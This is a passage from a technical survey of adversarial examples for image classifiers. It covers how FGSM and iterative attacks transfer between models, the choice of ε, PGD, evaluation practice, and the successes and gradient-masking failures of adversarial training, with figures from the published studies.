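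The ensemble of twelve maxout networks provides more evidence of transfer. Its error rate was 91.1% under an attack computed on the whole ensemble and 87.9% under an attack computed on just one member. That member has only a twelfth of the vote, so the perturbation must have misled many of the others too, although transfer is easier between networks this similar.

### How much two linear models must agree

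For two linear models, we can calculate how well a step transfers. Suppose an attacker computes the FGSM step on a model with weights w₁, so that η = ε·sign(w₁), and applies it to a model with weights w₂. The second model's score changes by

w₂·η = ε Σᵢ w₂ᵢ·sign(w₁ᵢ)

A pixel adds ε|w₂ᵢ| where the two weights have the same sign and subtracts ε|w₂ᵢ| where they have opposite signs. Let q be the share of the second model's total absolute weight, ‖w₂‖₁, that lies on pixels where the signs agree. Then

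w₂·η = ε‖w₂‖₁q − ε‖w₂‖₁(1 − q) = ε‖w₂‖₁(2q − 1)

If q is 1, the step computed on the first model works as well as one computed on the second. If q is 0.5, the step has no effect on the second model's score, and if q is below 0.5, it moves the score in the wrong direction.

In this example, the source model is the earlier four-pixel classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5), and the receiving model has weights (1, −2, −0.5, −0.5). The signs differ only at the third pixel, which carries 0.5 of the receiving model's total weight of 4, so q = 0.875. With ε = 0.2, the receiving model's score shifts by 0.2 × 4 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the two models swap roles, the shift is 0.8, so transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other.

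In the earlier 784-pixel example with ε = 0.25, the best step shifted the score by 9.8 and random signs typically shifted it by 0.35. If q is 0.6, a borrowed step shifts it by 9.8 × 0.2 = 1.96. When all weights have the same size, a borrowed step shifts the score (2q − 1)√n times as far as random signs typically do, where n is the number of inputs. At q = 0.6, that is 5.6 times as far for an MNIST digit and about 78 times as far for a 224 × 224 colour image.

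A shift far above noise may still be too small to change the label. A score of 5 would fall to 3.04, and the probability of the correct label would drop only from 99.3% to 95.4%. To push that score below zero, the attacker would need a q above 0.755 or, at q = 0.6, an ε of about 0.64. Steps computed on another model should therefore succeed less often than white-box attacks, and more often as ε grows.

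For the fast gradient method, the shift is ε‖w₂‖₂·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. Here cos θ replaces the factor 2q − 1.

### Different kinds of model, and models behind a service

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer on MNIST between five kinds of model:

- deep networks
- logistic regression
- support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between labels
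- decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests to the input
- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which go by the labels of the most similar training images

In their first experiment, they split the 50,000 training images into five non-overlapping sets and trained one model of each kind on each set. They then altered 10,000 test digits to fool each model, strongly enough that almost every model misclassified nearly all the examples made on it. For logistic regression and deep networks, they used FGSM with ε = 0.3. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of the examples made on one another, and deep networks at least 49%. The other three kinds of model were more resistant. The logistic regression result is what one would expect if linear models learn nearly the same weights from different samples.

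A second experiment tested transfer between different kinds of model, with ε = 0.25 for the FGSM attacks. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. Depending on which model the examples were made on, the tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, and the deep network between 0.82% and 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models was wrong on up to 44.14%. The comparison is uneven because the group could not adjust the size of the changes made by its decision tree attack, which were only about a tenth as large as those made by the other attacks.

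The results for the deep network fit poorly with the strong form of the 2014 hypothesis. If a deep network closely resembled a linear classifier, examples made on logistic regression should fool it nearly as often as they fool a support vector machine, but examples from any one source model fooled the deep network at most 38.27% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without using their parameters. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression model on the labels that came back, and used this substitute as the source model. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples and the Google classifier 88.94%. Such a substitute is trained to reproduce the receiving model's answers, so its weights probably agree with that model better than an independently trained model's would.

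The services were only partly black boxes, though. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) pointed out that attackers in such experiments control the training and test data, and only the model and the training process are hidden.

### ImageNet: any wrong label or a chosen one

Liu and colleagues studied transfer between five ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For the main comparison, they set the root-mean-square change per pixel value at about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with about one for the panda. The table gives the share of photographs that the networks still classified correctly, so a low figure means a successful attack.

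| Untargeted perturbation | Accuracy of the source model | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no source | 67–86% |
| FGSM | 0–13% | 8–46% |
| Fast gradient method | 1–5% | 7–25% |
| 100 steps of an optimiser | 0% | 5–39% |

All three attacks transferred much better than noise of the same size. Examples did not transfer much better between models of similar design. In the optimiser experiment, ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the examples made on VGG-16, and 18% and 21% of those made on the two larger ResNets.

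Much smaller perturbations hardly transferred. When the group kept the root-mean-square change below 1.6, the optimiser still fooled the source network on every photograph, but the other networks classified 84–100% of the altered photographs correctly. The finding that adversarial examples transfer easily between ImageNet networks therefore applies to perturbations considerably larger than the one in the panda example.

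A specific chosen label transferred to other networks far less often than a wrong label of any kind. For each photograph, the group picked a target label with a very different meaning. The optimiser made the source network output that label for every photograph, but the other networks did so for only 0–4% of them. A single targeted step along the gradient produced the chosen label only about 1% of the time, even on the source network.

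Liu and colleagues explained that the single step fails because it can reach few labels. They mapped the labels that each network gave to images on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. VGG-16's gradient and a random direction spanned the plane. No network gave more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across the whole plane, so a step along one line would usually miss the chosen label however far it went.

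Attacking several networks together worked better. The group ran the optimiser against an average of four networks and tested the result on the fifth, which gave the chosen label for 11–46% of the photographs. Untargeted attacks reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less, even with a smaller change of about 17. Averaging did not improve targeted single-step attacks.

The group also tested some of these images on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Of the targeted examples made on four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% got labels close in meaning to the target. For those made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. These figures are rough because the researchers judged the labels by eye. The test is still closer to a real black-box attack than the one with 800 queries.

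### Nearly perpendicular gradients

In their 2014 explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues had written that adversarial perturbations are highly aligned with a model's weight vectors and that different models learn similar functions. If the networks resembled one linear classifier, their input gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines between them of only 0.01 to 0.04. They concluded that the 2014 explanation does not hold for ImageNet.

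A cosine of 0.02 means that a small Euclidean step computed on one network raises another's loss by only 2% of what the best step of that length would achieve. This is strong evidence against a high degree of alignment. It does not rule out a weaker version of the account, because small agreements also add up across many pixels. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 inputs typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so the measured values are roughly 4 to 16 times what chance would give. (This assumes independent pixels. Neighbouring pixels in real gradients are related, so the true ratio is probably lower.)

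Gradients at the clean image are also a poor guide to how a model classifies images 23 grey levels away. When the group moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 alternated between right and wrong answers before its answers stayed wrong. By contrast, the 2014 paper had found long, unbroken stretches of wrong answers for its example of a 4. On the anemone fish plane, moving *against* the gradient, which should make the correct label more certain, also led to a wrong label sooner than moving in a random direction did.

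On the same plane, the regions where the five networks answered correctly had very similar outlines. Liu and colleagues thought this partly explained transfer, because the networks' decision boundaries, where one label changes to another, lie close together even though their gradients differ. They showed this for a single photograph.

The networks also tended to make the same mistakes. When two of them misclassified an FGSM example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13–43% of the time, although there were 999 possible wrong labels. All five gave some labels often, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which made up 7–15% of the wrong answers in the optimiser experiment. But chance agreement on these common labels would account for only a couple of percentage points.

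### Counting the directions that two models share

If adversarial examples fill broad regions, several independent directions could lead into them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count these directions by looking for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that each fooled a model.

Tramèr and colleagues' best method starts from the gradient. Suppose a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the largest possible first-order rise in loss to change the label. They proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular perturbations of the same length can reach that rise, or as many as there are input dimensions if that number is smaller. If a fifth of the maximum is enough, for example, there can be up to 25 such perturbations. They also showed how to construct them by tilting each one equally away from the gradient.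 Because the real loss is not linear, they then checked which perturbations fooled the model.

On MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 directions along which a change with a Euclidean length of at most 5 fooled a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Of these directions, 24.87 also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions, also of length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%, so the errors also fill the space between the directions.

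The group found far fewer directions for two convolutional networks, the type usually applied to photographs. The source had 15.18 on average, of which only 2.24 transferred. Random mixtures still fooled the source 80% of the time and the receiving model 63%. The paper's headline figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies only to the fully connected pair.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. They moved each digit in a fixed direction and recorded how far it had to move before each model's prediction changed. For two deep networks, the first model's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. A perturbation of about 2 would therefore typically cross both, and the attack used a perturbation of 5. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction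 of the nearest digit with another label, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Support vector machines were an exception when used as the source model, probably because of how the group implemented them.

Some of this similarity may come directly from the training data. For the task of telling 3s from 7s, the group computed the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted every digit by a length of 4 in the direction from its own average to the other. They did not use any model to choose this perturbation, but it lowered the accuracy of all four that they tested:

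| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which such a shift must make a model misclassify some inputs. The model's last layer has to respond to the difference between the two class averages, and the earlier layers have to preserve the direction of the shift reasonably well. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition and was the hardest to fool. The experiment supports the idea that the data give different models a common weakness, but it also suggests that a difference in averages explains less about convolutional networks than about simpler models. Later researchers developed the idea of a common weakness into an account based on shared predictive features.

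The group then built a case in which transfer fails. On ordinary 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels near the centre of each image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit, but a linear model can't compute a product. The linear model still relied on the digit's shape, while the quadratic model learned to use the two pixels. Small perturbations could still fool each model, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other. The dataset is artificial, and the group left open whether any real dataset behaves like this, but the result proves that two accurate models can both be vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples.

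### One step against many

An iterative attack takes several small gradient steps and usually fools its source model more often than FGSM does. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that iterative examples transfer less well than FGSM examples. They used four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initializations, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. For each attack, they altered 1,000 images with ε = 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

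The basic iterative method in the table repeats the FGSM step 20 times, with a step size of one grey level. The iterative least-likely-class method does the same but steps towards the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Error rate of the source, all images | Transfer rate, only images that fooled the source | Error rate of the other networks, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
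| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative method | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the source model, though they did not investigate this further. An MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is consistent with the suggestion. They searched for adversarial examples only within the small region around each digit where the source network is exactly linear. These perturbations transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method.

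FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method is smaller than it appears in the middle column. FGSM fools its source network on fewer images, and these are probably the easier ones, which another network would also tend to get wrong. The gap nearly disappears in the last column, which counts every image. It remains, however, under a stricter measure that counts an error only if the correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels. By that measure, the other networks' error rates on all images were 22–30% for FGSM and 13–19% for the basic iterative method.

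The two attacks may also produce perturbations of different sizes. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full 16 grey levels, while an iterative attack can move a pixel back and forth and leave it closer to its original value. At the same ε, FGSM's perturbation therefore tends to have a larger Euclidean length, and Kurakin and colleagues found that larger perturbations transfer better. When Liu and colleagues compared attacks of equal root-mean-square size, the 100-step optimiser transferred at least as well as FGSM. So the 2016 result holds for these particular iterative attacks under a max-norm limit, and attacks from 2017 onwards, such as those with momentum, changed the comparison.

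A larger test of a one-step attack appeared in 2017. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, altered 10,000 ImageNet images with a single step towards the least likely label, at ε = 16/256 of the pixel range. Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of the examples made on itself and 43.8% of those made on Inception v4. In the other direction, Inception v4 misclassified 60.2% of its own examples and 39.2% of those from v3. (For networks trained on adversarial examples, the borrowed ones were often the more damaging.)

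These error rates include images that the networks would have misclassified without an attack. In the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of clean images. If its clean error rate is the same here, the attack computed on v3 itself added about 48 percentage points of error and the attack computed on another network added about 22, so a little under half of the added error transferred.

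## 2016 and 2017: how far to step and how many times

In FGSM, ε limits how visible the attack is and sets how far from the clean image the attacker relies on the gradient computed there. A larger ε allows a larger perturbation, but the gradient then predicts the change in loss less accurately.

A two-pixel example shows how the second effect can win. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and M is the score of the wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so the classifier is wrong when M is above zero. If the attacker brightens the pixels by a and b grey levels, let

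M = −0.7 + 0.2a + 0.2b − 0.05b²

At the clean image, brightening either pixel raises M by 0.2 per grey level. With two labels, the loss rises whenever M does, so FGSM brightens both pixels by ε.

| ε, in grey levels | M predicted from the gradient | M after the FGSM step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 2.5 | −0.7 |

The attack fails at ε = 2, works at 4 and fails again at 6. At 8, M is back to its starting value. Brightening the second pixel helps only up to 2 grey levels, but FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. Because FGSM always goes to a corner of the box, it can get weaker as ε grows, even though the best possible attack can't, since the larger box contains the smaller one.

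### The effect of ε on an undefended network

Kurakin and colleagues measured this effect on Inception v3, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their main one-step attack was FGSM aimed at the label the network considered least likely. They chose this version because it was among the best for adversarial training, the main subject of their study. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, with ε in grey levels.

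| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Basic iterative, untargeted | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The single step lowered the network's accuracy almost as much with ε at 2 grey levels as at 16, and the network classified slightly more images correctly at 16 than at 8. A deeper version of the network showed the same pattern. The error rate under untargeted FGSM also levelled off, at about 63% to 69% for every ε from 2 to 32.

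Most of the images that the one-step attack missed could still be fooled, even though its figures stayed flat. The iterative version, aimed at the same label under the same limit, fooled the network on more than 99% of images at ε = 16. The gap between the two attacks grew from 7.5 percentage points at ε = 2 to almost 29 at ε = 16, as one would expect if the gradient at the clean image is a fair guide nearby and a poor one further away. However, the iterative attack also took more steps at larger values of ε, so the fall in accuracy under it reflects both the larger limit and the extra steps.

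Extra steps helped more with some objectives than with others. The untargeted iterative attack, called the basic iterative method, still left about a quarter of the images correctly classified, only slightly fewer than the single-step targeted attack did. It looks stronger under the stricter top-five measure from the transfer experiments, where its error rate on the source networks at ε = 16 was 70–76%, compared with 40–55% for FGSM.

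A classifier's accuracy under FGSM does eventually fall if ε is large enough. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that Inception v3's accuracy stayed about the same until ε = 32, then dropped slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. At that point each pixel's value had changed by half the brightness range, and people could not recognise the pictures either.

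### The basic iterative method

The same paper introduced the basic iterative method, which takes short steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

The procedure is:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its clean value, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value.
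5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

In FGSM, ε sets both how far the attacker follows the gradient and how much the input can change in total. Iterative methods use a separate step size, α, for how far the attacker follows each gradient, so ε only limits the total change.

In the two-pixel example with α = 1, both pixels get brighter for two steps. The derivative for the second pixel is then zero, so that pixel stays where it is while the first continues to the edge of the box. With ε = 8, M reaches 1.1 after eight steps, compared with −0.7 after the single step. In a real network, a pixel will rarely land exactly where its derivative is zero. It is more likely to overshoot and then move back and forth, which is one reason to prefer a small α.

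A smaller α requires more steps, however, because a pixel needs at least ε/α steps to get from its clean value to the edge of the box. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and the number of steps to ε + 4 or 1.25ε, whichever was smaller. This gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They described the rule as a heuristic that lets the image reach the edge while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

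The iterative perturbations were finer than those of FGSM and did not always reach the ε limit. They were also more likely to fail once the images were printed and photographed, so an attack that is stronger on the digital file can be weaker after printing. The group printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. One test used only images that the network had misclassified with high confidence before printing. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 5% of the photographed FGSM images, 60% of the basic iterative ones and 88% of those aimed at the least likely class. Each figure comes from about a hundred images, but the differences are large.

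### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the iterative attack as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising a function within limits. After each step, PGD moves the image to the nearest point in the permitted region. Under the max norm, this projection is the same clipping as before. Under the Euclidean norm, it shortens a perturbation that has become too long, leaving its direction unchanged. (The attack climbs the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative of the loss.)

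Their version starts from a random point in the box instead of the clean image. It therefore computes the first gradient at a different point, which helps if the gradient at the clean image is misleading. A random start also allows restarts, in which the attacker runs the attack several times from different starting points and needs only one run to succeed.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to find out whether it was missing much stronger adversarial examples. In a smaller set of runs, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off after a few steps. Across the restarts, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, although the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that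 their search could have missed an isolated point with a far higher loss.

These experiments also show limits to the linear account. As ε grew, the perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the clean image. Some that worked had a negative dot product with it, so a linear approximation would have predicted a lower loss. For small ε, the group found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. An undefended model also does not always require a stronger attack than FGSM, which reduced the accuracy of one MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

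The number of gradients is a reasonable measure of an attack's cost.

| Attack | ε | α | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any | same as ε | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 |
| PGD, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 |
| PGD with 20 restarts, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 800 |

The strongest MNIST test in the paper used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image. An attack with a random start can need extra steps, because a pixel that starts 0.3 below its clean value can reach only 0.1 above it in 40 steps of 0.01. Crossing the whole box takes 2ε/α steps, which is 60 here.

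### Fast rather than optimal

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner tested whether FGSM's weakness comes only from a badly chosen ε. For each image, they tried many values of ε and kept the smallest that produced the chosen label. They counted the attack as a failure only if no value worked. They searched over ε in the same way for the iterative sign attack, with α fixed at 1/256.

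| Data and target label | FGSM success | Iterative success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 42% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51% | 100% |
| ImageNet, random | 2% | 99% |
| ImageNet, least likely | 0% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the iterative attack needed an average ε of only 0.01 to reach a random label. In untargeted attacks on the same network, the single-step and iterative methods both succeeded on every image with an average ε of 0.004, about one grey level. The single step's direction was therefore good enough to leave the correct label's region, but one line seldom passes through the region of a particular other label. Liu and colleagues had found the same when they mapped the labels around a photograph.

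Carlini and Wagner wrote that FGSM was "designed to be fast, rather than optimal". Changing ε changes only the length of the step, so it cannot correct the step's direction when the linear approximation is wrong.

The search over ε also means that two experiments labelled "FGSM" may measure different things. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for attacks, computes one gradient and then searches for the smallest ε that fools the model. This gives a distance for each image, while the 2014 experiments gave an error rate at a fixed ε. When a larger ε doesn't always do more damage, as in the two-pixel example, the search can succeed where a larger fixed ε would fail.

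### The usual values of ε and their units

Max-norm attacks usually limit the change to each pixel, ε, to 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 or 16/255 for ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The justifications for these conventions differ. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 grey levels because people saw such changes as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks already caused many errors. *Auto-ART* (2026) traces the CIFAR-10 limit to Mądry and colleagues, who wrote it as ε = 8. On MNIST, a change of 0.3 is plainly visible, but the digit stays readable.

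A limit of 0.5 is too large to be meaningful for images, because an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck. Mądry and colleagues used this to criticise an earlier study that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. For accuracy to be that high, FGSM must have missed some of the classifier's errors.

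The value of ε depends on the pixel scale. A change of 8 grey levels is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.063 on a scale from −1 to 1. A change of 16 grey levels is also 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.063 is ambiguous unless the author states the range.

Normalisation is a more common source of mistakes. Many networks subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, σ, so a pixel change of ε becomes ε/σ at the network's input. If σ is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. A programmer who adds 8/255 directly to the normalised input changes the pixels by only 2/255, which makes the model appear more robust than it is. If σ differs between colour channels, so does the converted limit. The simplest solution is to treat normalisation as the model's first layer and attack the raw pixels.

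An FGSM step of a whole number of grey levels turns an 8-bit image into another valid 8-bit image, but other attacks may produce fractional pixel values that are rounded when the image is saved. Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1 but can spoil attacks that make much smaller changes, so they counted successes only after rounding.

### How researchers use FGSM in evaluations now

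A successful FGSM attack proves that a model has adversarial examples within ε. A failed one proves very little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, accepts FGSM as one part of an evaluation but never as the only attack. One reason is gradient masking, in which the gradient near an image stops being a useful guide although adversarial examples remain. (Training on one-step examples can cause this.)

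FGSM is still useful for checking whether an evaluation makes sense. An iterative attack with the same ε should do better than a single step because it has more chances to find an error. If it does worse, the attack may have a bug or the model may be masking its gradients. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports an exchange about this check, part of a dispute over a published defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers replied that the rule holds only if the iterative attack leaves already misclassified images alone. They have a point, since further steps can push a wrong answer back to the right one, but an attacker can avoid this by keeping the best image found so far.

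Another check is whether the loss on FGSM examples rises with ε. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports both checks as evidence against gradient masking. The rising loss is weaker evidence, because undefended Inception v3 classified slightly more one-step examples correctly at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, and the two-pixel example shows that ordinary curvature can also make the loss fall. A model that fails this check should be examined further, but the failure alone doesn't prove masking.

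The standard tool for the main measurement is AutoAttack, which the public ranking RobustBench uses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers applied it to more than 50 defended models, they found that the published accuracy under attack was often more than ten percentage points too high.

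AutoAttack takes up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image, compared with two for FGSM. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) give this figure in *Adversarial Frontiers* and object that the benchmark tests each model at a single ε, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under the max norm. They prefer to plot accuracy against ε, using attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. When they varied ε, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the max-norm ranking, so a model's rank depends partly on which ε the benchmark's designers chose.

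FGSM is still used where compute is limited. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test in a benchmark task and says the result covers only one kind of weakness. But the task's hardened models had also been trained on FGSM perturbations. The 2019 guidelines warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

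## From 2016: training networks on one-step examples

Because FGSM is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every step of training. They trained a maxout network on MNIST to minimise the average of its loss on the clean image and its loss on the FGSM version:

½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They recomputed the FGSM images from the current weights throughout training, but each weight update treated the perturbation as fixed. The sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so the gradient couldn't account for how the perturbation would change with the weights.

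### Apparent success on MNIST

Adversarial training reduced the error rate on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits in 10,000. The group then enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600. With ordinary training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error rate of 1.14%, but five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782%.

The effect on FGSM examples was much larger. At ε = 0.25, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect. A network trained on digits with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε had an FGSM error rate of 86.2%, and one trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε had a rate of 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise rarely produces the harder-to-classify images that FGSM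 finds.

In the 2014 paper, the adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples made on the original network and 17.9% of those made on itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker with full access to a network should do better than one who uses perturbations made on another. The gap was small, and the paper did not pursue it.

### Failure against iterative attacks on ImageNet

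Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to Inception v3 in 2016. They replaced half of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial versions, using a single step towards the least likely label. With a fixed ε, the network became robust only to examples made with that value, so they drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 grey levels. The table gives the trained network's accuracy.

| Attack on the trained network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
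|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative, untargeted | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44 percentage points under the one-step attack, but by less than one point under the iterative version of that attack. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. The group also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust.

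Kurakin and colleagues still thought the training gave some protection. Iterative examples had transferred poorly in their experiments, so an attacker without access to the network would have to rely on one-step examples, which the network resisted. This argument assumes that the network would resist one-step examples generated from other models as well as it resisted those generated from itself.

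### Label leaking

The group trained on steps towards the least likely label because a network trained on FGSM images had classified them more accurately than clean images. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation is simple enough for a network to recognise. In logistic regression, for example, the attacker subtracts the same pattern from every image with label 1 and adds it to every image with label −1. A second, more flexible network that could detect this pattern could identify the correct label without using the rest of the picture.

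The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. The group recommended that evaluators replace the correct label in FGSM with the model's own prediction, so that the perturbation contains no label information beyond that prediction. This substitution works less well for training. Networks trained with it had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training and 72.2% after training on steps towards the least likely label.

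The 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, but only for 79 of the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. It made far more errors of other kinds under attack, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

### Gradient masking

Label leaking can't explain the ImageNet failure, because the network in the table trained on steps that did not use the correct label. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the training objective. In one-step adversarial training, the objective is a low loss at the single point that the attack reaches. A network can achieve this equally well by having a low loss everywhere in the box of permitted images, or by having a gradient that leads the attack to a harmless point while the loss stays high elsewhere in the box.

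An example with one pixel shows how cheap the second solution can be. As before, M is the score of the wrong label minus the score of the correct one, and d is the change to the pixel in grey levels. Suppose M = −1 + 0.2d before adversarial training. With ε = 8, FGSM brightens the pixel by 8, M reaches 0.6, and the network is wrong. Training could halve the slope, so that M would reach only −0.2. Or it could reverse the slope within one grey level of the clean image and leave it at 0.2 everywhere else:

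| d | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

FGSM now darkens the pixel, and M falls to −2.2. The loss on the FGSM image is even lower than with the halved slope, but the adversarial example at d = 8 still exists. An attacker who computes the step on a different model that lacks the reversed stretch will brighten the pixel and find that example.

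Measurements on Inception v3 are consistent with this. Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary network with the adversarially trained one from 2016, at ε = 16/256 of the pixel range. Both misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Error, one step computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error, one step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
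| One-step loss as a share of the iterative loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and iterative perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Adversarial examples made with the network's own gradient raised its error rate by less than five percentage points above the clean rate, while those made with Inception v4's gradient raised it by more than fourteen. This contradicts the argument that the 2016 network would be safe from attackers who had no access to it.

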